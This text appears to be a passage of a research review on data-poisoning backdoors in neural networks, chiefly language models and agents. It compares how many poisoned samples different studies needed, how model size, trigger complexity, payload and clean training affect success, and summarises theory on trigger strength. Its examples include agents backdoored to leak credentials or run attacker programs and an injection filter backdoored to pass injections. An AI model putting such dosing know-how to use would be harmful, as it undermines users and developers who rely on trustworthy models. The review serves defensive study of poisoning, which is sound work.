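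That comparison is a little unfair, because the 250 poisoned images in the smaller set replaced every clean image of one class. But the drop also appears with 100 poisoned images, which left 150 clean ones in the class. In that case, going from 2,500 training images to 10,000 cut the success rate of feature collision from 59% to 23% and that of convex polytope from 38% to 19%. The two backdoor attacks never succeeded more than 10% of the time in these tests, so the results don't show whether adding clean data weakens backdoors too.

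### How an experiment can separate the two

If a training set contains k poisoned samples and N clean ones, then

poison fraction = k / (k + N).

Any two of these quantities determine the third. If N stays the same, the count and the fraction rise together, and either could explain a higher ASR. Most studies of image backdoors keep N fixed, as does *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which gives its thresholds both as counts and as percentages of what appears to be a single dataset of about 550 samples. If the fraction stays the same, as in the table above, the count and the amount of clean data rise together.

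An experiment can separate the two possibilities by keeping k fixed and adding clean data. The ASR stays level if only the count matters and falls if only the fraction matters. In the second case, an attacker facing ten times as much clean data needs ten times as many poisoned samples to restore the ASR. The amount of clean data has to vary widely for these predictions to differ clearly. Ideally the model, the training settings and the kind of clean data stay the same, but it isn't possible to hold everything constant, because training for the same number of passes through a larger dataset takes more steps.

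In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned the data for contrastive learning, which trains a model to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations. They put a small patch on some pictures and gave them captions describing the target class. With 300 such pictures in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%, the ASR was about 50%.

They then shrank the dataset. Measuring the ASR precisely required 32 trained models for every setting, so they used a score that takes less compute. It compares how similar the model's representations of two patched pictures are with how similar its representations of two ordinary pictures are. With 300 poisoned pictures, the score hardly changed between 50,000 training examples and 3 million. With 75, it was steady up to a million examples but fell at 2 million and 3 million.

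Carlini and Terzis suggest that once there are enough poisoned samples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. Their results could also mean that the attack needs a minimum share of poisoned samples, though a very small one. The 300 poisoned pictures never made up less than 0.01% of the data, and the attack with 75 weakened only when their share fell to about 0.004%. If the minimum is between 0.004% and 0.0075%, 300 pictures would begin to fail in a dataset of 4 to 8 million. Carlini and Terzis did not extend this test beyond 3 million examples because of the cost.

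### 250 documents in 72 language models

Souly and colleagues ran a much larger study on language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

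The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Many other backdoors can only be measured after further training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations.

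With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size. Perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, and a rise of 50 counted as a success. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up a share of the training tokens about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest model on its standard dataset, yet the effect was about the same. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, and this was clearest with 500 documents.

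The larger models were also trained on more clean data, which makes the effects of model size and data hard to separate. Larger language models tend to learn from fewer examples, so the extra parameters might strengthen the backdoor while the extra clean data slightly weakens it, and the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The runs on half and double the standard amount of data avoid the problem because they compare models of the same size, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

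The distinction may not matter much to an attacker, since developers usually increase model size and data together. It matters more to a developer who wants to dilute possible poison by training the same model on more text. The results over the fourfold range give little reason to expect that to work, but they don't rule out an effect at much larger ratios.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues kept the model fixed. They took a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the ASR was similar across these shares, although the runs with lower shares had also been trained on much more clean data.

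They also started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. A batch is the group of samples a model processes before each update to its weights. With the same learning rate throughout, four fully poisoned batches gave a high ASR in all three cases, and the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no visible difference.

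The way poisoned samples were grouped into batches did matter somewhat. When each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion of poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and putting more poisoned samples in each batch spreads them over fewer updates. The effect appeared only when batches held many poisoned samples, which is unlikely if an attacker has scattered a few hundred documents across a huge dataset.

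### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it is cheap enough to test a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-answer pairs. In all three, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Training on the largest dataset was expensive, so they ran most of its settings only once.

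They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the ASR. But the added data consisted entirely of harmless instructions, and every dataset had exactly one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for each poisoned sample. These refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones, and the experiment doesn't show how adding many more of them would affect the ASR.

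Souly and colleagues also used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit their results. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, it found

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the total number of training samples and k is the poison count. With no poisoned samples, the exponent is 1 and the ASR is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each added poisoned sample makes the exponent a tenth smaller, and as the exponent approaches zero the ASR approaches 100%. Solving for k shows that the number needed for a given ASR grows roughly as log log n, which is extremely slow. According to the formula, reaching 80% takes only about a sixth more poisoned samples with a total of 100,000 than with a total of 1,000.

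The formula for Llama has a similar form, while the formula for Pythia doesn't include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula. The formulas are therefore more useful for summarizing these results than for predicting results on much larger datasets.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In training sets of 1,000 samples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned samples at higher learning rates. So a figure like "50 to 90" is specific to the model, backdoor and training settings used.

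### A threshold of 750 for a harder task

Switching languages is a simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated one in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. When the system date reached a chosen year, the agent did its normal work but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply.

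They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, 161 times. The number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever the amount of benign data, and success became common from about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the same runs by poisoned share, they found no steady trend:

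| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs that installed the backdoor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor is installed, and that a larger clean dataset gives no protection. The best support comes from the smallest clean dataset, where no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even though 750 made up 49% of the data.

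The evidence against the share is weaker than the paper suggests. Success rises with the share, apart from one dip that rests on 17 runs. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so high counts and high shares mostly occurred together. Even with the largest benign set, 750 poisoned examples were 19% of the total. All 18 runs in the lowest band of shares therefore had fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and would have failed whether the number or the share mattered. The experiment cannot show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 benign ones.

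The random seed also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their seed, and their ASRs were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one model size and one type of attack, and declined to estimate the probability of success for any particular combination.

The balance between poisoned and benign data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were in the majority. The other 20 had learned the malicious command but often issued it without the trigger, which makes the backdoor much easier to notice. An attacker with plenty of poisoned examples may therefore benefit from more clean data.

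### Poisoning that does depend on the mixture

Clean data can also strengthen the effect of poison directly. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on 600 poisoned examples gave a model a persona, and adding clean examples of the same kind made the persona appear more often. For Qwen3-8B, the persona's average rate was between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% of the data was poisoned, but at most 4.9% when 60% or more was poisoned.

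The model picked up the persona only when the clean data were of the same kind as the poisoned data. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, it almost never showed the persona, though those runs used training sets of other sizes, so the comparison is not exact. The experiments also measured a persona trait rather than the success rate of an ordinary trigger, so backdoors may respond differently. Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about Souly's fine-tuning result for Llama, where only the harmless instruction data increased.

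Other attacks aim to shift a model's behaviour in general, with no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred an answer favoured by the attacker. A model with 65 million parameters did so 55.3% of the time without poisoning, 58.3% with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, 64.8% with 0.01% and 73.9% with 0.1%. The increase was gradual, with no sign of a threshold. The number of poisoned tokens rose along with their share, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

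The share is a more natural measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses it to study how much poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text. In that case, clean and poisoned data train the model toward different outputs on the same inputs. With a backdoor, clean data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns about the trigger from the poisoned samples. This difference probably explains much of why extra clean images weakened Schwarzschild's triggerless attacks, while extra clean text hardly affected Souly's backdoors.

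### How constant is "near-constant"?

The required number is roughly constant for a given backdoor but differs widely between backdoors. The gibberish backdoor took 250 documents in pretraining, the German one took 50 to 90 samples in fine-tuning, and the agent that leaked credentials took at least 750. These figures come from different models and training methods, so they don't measure how much harder one behaviour is to implant than another. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as agent backdoors planted in pretraining, need more poisoned data.

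Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. Leading developers train on much more text than that. A dilution effect too small to detect over a twentyfold increase in data could become important over a thousandfold one. This could resemble Carlini and Terzis's results with 75 poisoned pictures, where the attack's success did not change over a wide range of dataset sizes and then declined.

The order of the data matters too. Most of these experiments scattered the poisoned samples at random. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean data that followed weakened the backdoor until the ASR was close to zero after about 100,000 clean samples. With this ordering, the amount of clean data matters a great deal even when the number of poisoned samples is fixed.

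Placing the poisoned samples at the end of training worked well with 100 or more samples but failed with 20, although 20 were enough to plant a backdoor when they came at the start. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that the earlier clean training leaves the weights in a state where the backdoor is harder to learn. Poisoning at the end was much less effective when they lowered the learning rate steadily during training, as developers often do, because the last samples then barely changed the weights.

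## What raises or lowers the number of poisoned samples needed?

Larger models usually need fewer poisoned samples to learn a backdoor, and complicated triggers need more. Later training on clean data weakens some backdoors and leaves others intact. Results can vary widely between experiments. In one, 15 poisoned samples gave a 7-billion-parameter classifier an attack success rate of 96%. In another, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a 4-billion-parameter agent a backdoor that worked on only a tenth of the test prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt.

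### From failure to success in a dozen samples

LoRA reduces the compute needed to fine-tune a language model by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. People can share adapters online and add them to their own copies of the model. For *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle poisoned adapters that turn a language model into a security filter. The filter labels each prompt as either harmless or an "injection", an attempt to slip unwanted instructions into an AI system. The backdoor makes the filter label an injection as harmless when the trigger, a short citation of an internet standard, comes before the injection.

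Lelle added between 3 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and tested each filter on 60 injections. Most figures below are averages over three training runs, and those with an asterisk come from one run:

| Poison count | ASR, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ASR, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0%* | 6% |
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 7 | not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
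| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 23 | 92% | not tested |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

With the smaller model, ten poisoned examples had no more effect than none, while 25 worked every time. Lelle then tested every count from 15 to 24 and found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply but gradually. Results were least predictable in the middle of the rise. At 22 examples the average ASR was 69%, lower than the 79% at 21, and the standard deviation between runs was 22 points. Lelle attributes this to which injections were picked for poisoning. That may be right, but the random seed that determined the selection also determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so any of the three could be responsible.

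The slope is probably so steep partly because ASR counts only the filter's most likely answer. ASR therefore stays at zero while the trigger makes "harmless" only somewhat more likely. Once the trigger outweighs the content of a typical injection, many answers flip at about the same poison count. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98% on both sides of the threshold, so measuring it would not reveal the jump.

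Extra poisoned samples also make variations of the trigger work more often. In one run with 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of injections, and similar citations of other standards worked on 26%. With 25 examples, they worked on 100% and 92%. An attacker who wants to vary the trigger at test time therefore needs slightly more samples than one who repeats it exactly.

The adapter's rank, which determines how many weights it adds to the model, also matters. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the rank from 16 to 8 cut the smaller model's ASR from 100% to 53%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 left the ASR at 100%.

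### Larger models usually need fewer samples

The smaller model in Lelle's experiment needed 23 poisoned examples to pass an ASR of 90%, and the larger one needed between 11 and 15. This fits the hypothesis behind *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had earlier compared models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, each trained with 100 poisoned examples, and its results also fit the hypothesis. The model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the misclassification rate of the smallest, and larger models reached a given rate in fewer training steps. In the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the biggest changes came after three to six passes through the data, so stopping training early might limit the damage.

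Not every experiment shows an effect of model size. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and the ASR was close to 100% at every size. The paper's standard recipe used 300 poisoned samples and 3,000 clean ones. If this experiment used the same recipe, even the smallest model probably had far more poisoned samples than it needed, and a difference would show only with fewer. The same may be true of the paper's tests with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32, which all reached 100%.

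Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing commands. The backdoor makes the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer.

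They tried two triggers. One is an ordinary string, a type of file path that can turn up in a user's own request. The other is a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 prompts with the trigger, 32 times each. Their main score is the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once, because an attacker may get many chances and need only one success. These are the results at the end of all training, averaged over three seeds:

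| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary string, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size, which Souly and colleagues' main pretraining runs do not. The trend is clear from the smallest model to the largest but less certain in between. With the ordinary string, the three runs at 0.6 billion parameters ranged from 0.5% to 31%, and those at 1.7 billion ranged from 24% to 84%.

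The two ways of scoring also give very different impressions of the danger. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 10.9%, this comes to over 97%, but the measured figure was 51.9%. The gap arose because some seeds produced much stronger backdoors than others and because each agent's successes clustered on certain prompts. The attack would therefore fail on some prompts even after many more tries.

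Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining rarely seen associations through later training. They found no sign of the trend levelling off at 4 billion parameters. Nobody has run this experiment at the scale of leading models, which are far larger.

### Complicated triggers need more samples

Lelle repeated the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a trigger about twice as long, made mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 79%, compared with 100% for the original trigger. The new trigger differed in length, wording and meaning, so the result doesn't show which of these made it harder to learn.

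Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, varied complexity more systematically. The trigger was a set of k strings, and the backdoor was supposed to activate only if all k appeared in the input. With k = 10, for example, the model has to learn to ignore inputs that contain only nine of the strings. Kaneko fine-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples, and recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%, counting both failures to activate and activations without the full trigger. The number of examples needed rose with k.

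Kaneko also trained a defender's model to recognise whether an input contains the trigger. The number of examples it needed rose along with the number the attacker needed. At every k, the attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step below it on the list of sample sizes. Each step is roughly a factor of three, so the experiment could miss smaller differences.

A short proof explains why the two numbers should be close. Suppose an attacker's training produces a model that misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and wrongly misbehaves on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone can then test an input for the trigger by giving it to the model and seeing whether it misbehaves. This test is wrong on at most

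max(ε₀, ε₁)

of inputs. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate test, and so never needs more examples than the attacker. The proof applies when information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

In practice, the hard part for the defender is getting those examples. Kaneko tested a defender who didn't know the trigger and used an existing search method to find inputs that set off the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the number was about one step higher. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A more complicated trigger means the attacker needs more samples, but the increase can be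 even larger for a defender who starts without examples.

For some triggers, adding samples may not help at all. In another of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers x₁ to x₁₆, each between 0 and 1,023. The attacker chose secret weights w₁ to w₁₆, and an input counted as triggered if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where "mod 1,024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024. In the simple version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the trigger depends on a single secret position in the list. In the hard version all the weights are random. Half of all inputs are triggered in both versions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. These are the ranges across four language models:

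| Triggered training examples | Accuracy, one secret position | Accuracy, 16 random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 50–51% |

Even the simple rule took thousands of examples, far more than the few dozen that can be enough for a fixed phrase. On the hard rule, the models never did better than chance on new inputs, although they had memorised many of their training examples and classified 82% to 87% of them correctly. ASR alone would have suggested partial success for one model, which misbehaved on 30% of triggered inputs, but it also misbehaved on 30% of the others. Kaneko picked the hard rule because ordinary training methods are known to fail on rules of this type, and a real attacker would have little reason to use one.

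Models can also easily learn triggers that aren't text, such as the length of the input. Wen and colleagues trained a news topic classifier to choose the attacker's topic once an article reached a certain number of tokens. With 90 poisoned samples, the ASR averaged 91.43% (± 8.49 points), and it approached 100% when about 5% of the training data was poisoned. The test inputs included articles that really were about the target topic, so an unpoisoned model already scored around 25%, and the backdoor accounts for a large part of the 91% but not all of it.

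Unlike a rare phrase, a certain text length also occurs naturally in clean data. Wen and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding clean, correctly labeled articles that met the length condition. When the number of these articles rose from 20 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 78% for a trigger that required one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% for a trigger that covered every length above a threshold. More clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor when some of it contains the trigger.

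Wen and colleagues also combined the length condition with a special word at the start of the input. After ordinary training, the model responded to the word even when the input was too short. The word was a much clearer signal than the length, so the model partly ignored length. They had to change the mix of training examples so that the backdoor activated only when both conditions were met.

### Does a more complicated payload need more?

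The number of poisoned samples needed may depend on the payload, which is what the backdoor makes the model do. In Souly and colleagues' work, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues' agents had to write a specific working command, and small amounts of poison achieved very little. All five of their runs with 250 poisoned documents scored 0%.

They also lowered the amount of poison step by step for the model with 4 billion parameters, using the rare string as the trigger. Each row is a single training run:

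| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The two lowest scores amount to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the small rise at the bottom of the table is probably noise. The backdoor did survive in some form, because the agents never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The drop from the first row to the second may look steeper than it is, because the first row shows the most successful of three runs at that dose, which averaged 10.5%.

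The clean corpus stayed the same size throughout, so this series can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller corpora, but they changed the model size at the same time and used one seed for each setting. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% after training on 40 billion tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.8% after training on 100 billion.

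That comparison alone doesn't show that the extra clean text diluted the poison. The 20.8% is higher than the score of any run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the best of which scored 9.4%. Those runs had both a higher count and a higher share of poison, so something else must have had a large effect, perhaps the random seed or the shorter training.

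Comparing document counts also exaggerates the gap between the agent backdoor and the gibberish one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, against roughly 1,700 for Souly and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. With similar amounts of poisoned text, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, while the agent backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents had about an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues', so their failure is less surprising than it first appears.

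The more demanding payload may well explain much of the remaining difference. To produce gibberish, the model only has to stop writing sensibly, whereas a command fails if important parts of it are wrong. But the experiments also used different triggers, and Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish during pretraining, before later training could interfere. To isolate the payload's effect, researchers would need to vary the payload while keeping the model, trigger and training the same.

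The attack may also work better when the payload fits the user's request. With the same payload and the same share of poisoned data, the largest model scored 92.7% with the ordinary string and 10.5% with the rare one, and the surrounding requests may explain part of this gap. Prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, so fetching and running a program was a fairly natural response. Prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated work, such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any requests to download or install software.

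### Clean training afterwards

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the first stage of this training used clean data, yet it made the backdoor work more often. After pretraining alone, the largest models wrote the malicious command in response to the ordinary string on an average of 30% of prompts (1% to 85% across seeds). After fine-tuning on more than 140,000 clean examples, the average was 92%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, and that the backdoor could take effect once fine-tuning had taught it to them. A developer who tests a model only before fine-tuning could therefore miss a backdoor that works well in the finished product.

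Two further stages of clean training changed the scores little. The score was 91.3% after training on examples of preferred and rejected answers, and 92.7% after training on automatically graded command-line tasks. For the rare string, the scores after the three stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The last two stages used only about 9,400 pairs of answers and 200 tasks, so they are a weak test of whether more clean training would remove the backdoor.

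Further training on clean data has weakened other backdoors more. Wen and colleagues' backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, when the input exceeded a certain length. Before further training, the attack worked on every test input that was a few tokens over the threshold. After the model was fine-tuned on clean data to sort news articles, the attack worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model that never had a backdoor, so the developer would have seen nothing wrong. Training on clean samples after all the poisoned ones almost erased Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor.

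Hu and colleagues' backdoor may have lasted better because they used far more poison and spread it throughout pretraining. None of these studies varied the poison count and the amount of later training together, so they don't show how many extra poisoned samples would offset a given amount of clean training.

The content of the poisoned documents can matter more than these other factors. Hu and colleagues compared two document designs with the same share of training tokens and the same ordinary-string trigger and payload. After identical clean training, the largest model scored 92.7% with one design and 3.2% with the other. They suggest that clean training may easily overwrite what the weaker design teaches. However, the weaker design also scored 0% before any clean training, when the models had not yet learned the conversation format, so it is unclear whether the models learned the backdoor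 and then lost it or never learned it properly.

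## How does trigger strength trade against the share of poisoned data?

Attackers can make up for a smaller share of poisoned data with a stronger trigger. How much stronger depends on how the victim's model learns. In one mathematical model, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against a model that adapts its internal features to the data. Experiments on real networks also show a trade-off, but not at these exact rates.

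### What determines the error on triggered inputs

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved limits on the errors of a poisoned model with two classes. The attacker poisons a share ρ of the whole training set by adding the same trigger η to each chosen input and giving it the target label. When "error" means the average gap between the probability the model assigns and the correct one, their upper bounds are

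error on clean inputs ≤ (R + h)/(1 − ρ),

error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + h)/ρ.

R is the model's error on new samples from the same poisoned mixture it trained on, and it usually shrinks as the training set grows. The term h measures how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. It is the share of a class's clean inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's ℓ2 size from the class centre, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class has the larger share. The bounds assume that clean data thin out away from the centre of each class, and that the trigger is large enough relative to any gap between the classes along the trigger's direction.

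The bounds therefore depend on the poisoned share ρ, the trigger's size and direction, and the spread of the clean data. A small ρ raises the bound for triggered inputs, and a large ρ raises the bound for clean inputs. A larger trigger makes h smaller, as does a trigger direction in which the clean data vary little. Wang and colleagues proved that the direction of lowest variance is best.

Overlap hurts the attacker because a poisoned image with a very faint trigger looks like an ordinary image with the wrong label. The model can't fit both, so its accuracy suffers on clean images as well as triggered ones. Wang and colleagues saw both effects when they poisoned 5% of the training data with a small square patch and varied its brightness:

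| Patch brightness (0–255) | MNIST, triggered images | MNIST, clean images | CIFAR-10, triggered images | CIFAR-10, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 51% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the model gave the attacker's label to 41% of triggered images when 0.1% of the data was poisoned and to 92% when 1% was poisoned, with the trigger's brightness fixed at 5. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98% even with half of the data poisoned, and fell to 42% only when 99% was poisoned.

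The bounds give a rough estimate of the trade-off if clean data follow a normal distribution along the trigger's direction and R is small enough to ignore. Keeping the bound on triggered inputs at 0.1 then takes a trigger of about 13 standard deviations when ρ is 1%, and about 18 when ρ is 0.01%. Cutting the share of poisoned data a hundredfold therefore requires only about a third more trigger strength. But R is divided by ρ, so the model's ordinary learning error must also fall a hundredfold, which usually takes much more training data.

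Wang and colleagues also studied how the trigger must grow with the training set, counting an attack as successful only if its errors shrink as fast as those of an unpoisoned model. For normally distributed data, the trigger's ℓ2 size must then grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training samples. Going from 10,000 samples to a million raises the required size by about 22%. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small.

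These growth results assume a fixed share of poisoned data. Wang and colleagues left open what happens when that share shrinks towards zero, which is the usual situation for an attacker with a few samples in a huge dataset.

### Lazy training and feature learning

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out budget curves, which give the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate (ASR) at each share of poisoned data. The paper compares two ways a model can learn.

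A neural network converts its input into internal features and combines them into an answer. In lazy training, the features hardly change from their random starting values, and the network learns mainly by adjusting how it combines them. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features themselves adapt to the data. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) associates lazy training with extremely wide networks and large initial weights. The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) presents feature learning as the better description of networks used in practice.

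Lazy training is much easier to analyse, so earlier estimates of how strong a trigger or how much poisoned data an attacker needs often assumed it. If practical networks learn features and this lets backdoors succeed with weaker triggers or less poisoned data, those estimates are too high. The division into lazy and feature-learning regimes is a simplification, though. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning takes more varied forms than these two categories cover.

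### A model with three clusters

Seddik and Seddik's attacker wants inputs from a source class to receive the label of a target class. The training data form three clusters:

- clean source points, centred at μ, with label +1, which make up (1 − π)/2 of the data;
- clean target points, centred at −μ, with label −1, which make up half of the data;
- poisoned points, centred at μ + αv, with label −1, which make up π/2 of the data.

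Here π is the poisoned share of the source class, so the poisoned share of the whole training set is π/2. The trigger's direction v has length 1, so α is the trigger's ℓ2 size. The attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. The points in each cluster are normally distributed around its centre, and all clusters have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the points vary in each direction.

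Two numbers summarise the geometry:

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

S is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, relative to the scatter. The best possible clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. T converts the trigger to the same units, so the trigger moves a point by A = αT standard deviations. The budget curves assume the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, because otherwise even a clean classifier would react to the trigger.

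The lazy model is a linear classifier:

f(x) = w·x + c.

It predicts +1 when f is positive and −1 when f is negative. The feature-learning model is a quadratic neuron, which adds the square of one feature:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The direction u determines which feature the neuron measures, and β determines how strongly it responds. Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most to the trigger. They then trained the remaining weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between f and the label.

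### Why the square makes such a difference

Let s be a point's position along the trigger's direction, in standard deviations. Clean points scatter around s = 0 whatever their label, while poisoned points scatter around s = A and all have the label −1. Poisoned points make up π/2 of the data, so the average product of s and the label is −πA/2.

Least squares gives a feature more weight the more closely it follows the label. For small π, the linear classifier therefore gives s a negative weight proportional to πA. A triggered input has an s of about A, so the trigger pushes f towards the target class by an amount proportional to

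πA × A = πA² = πα²T².

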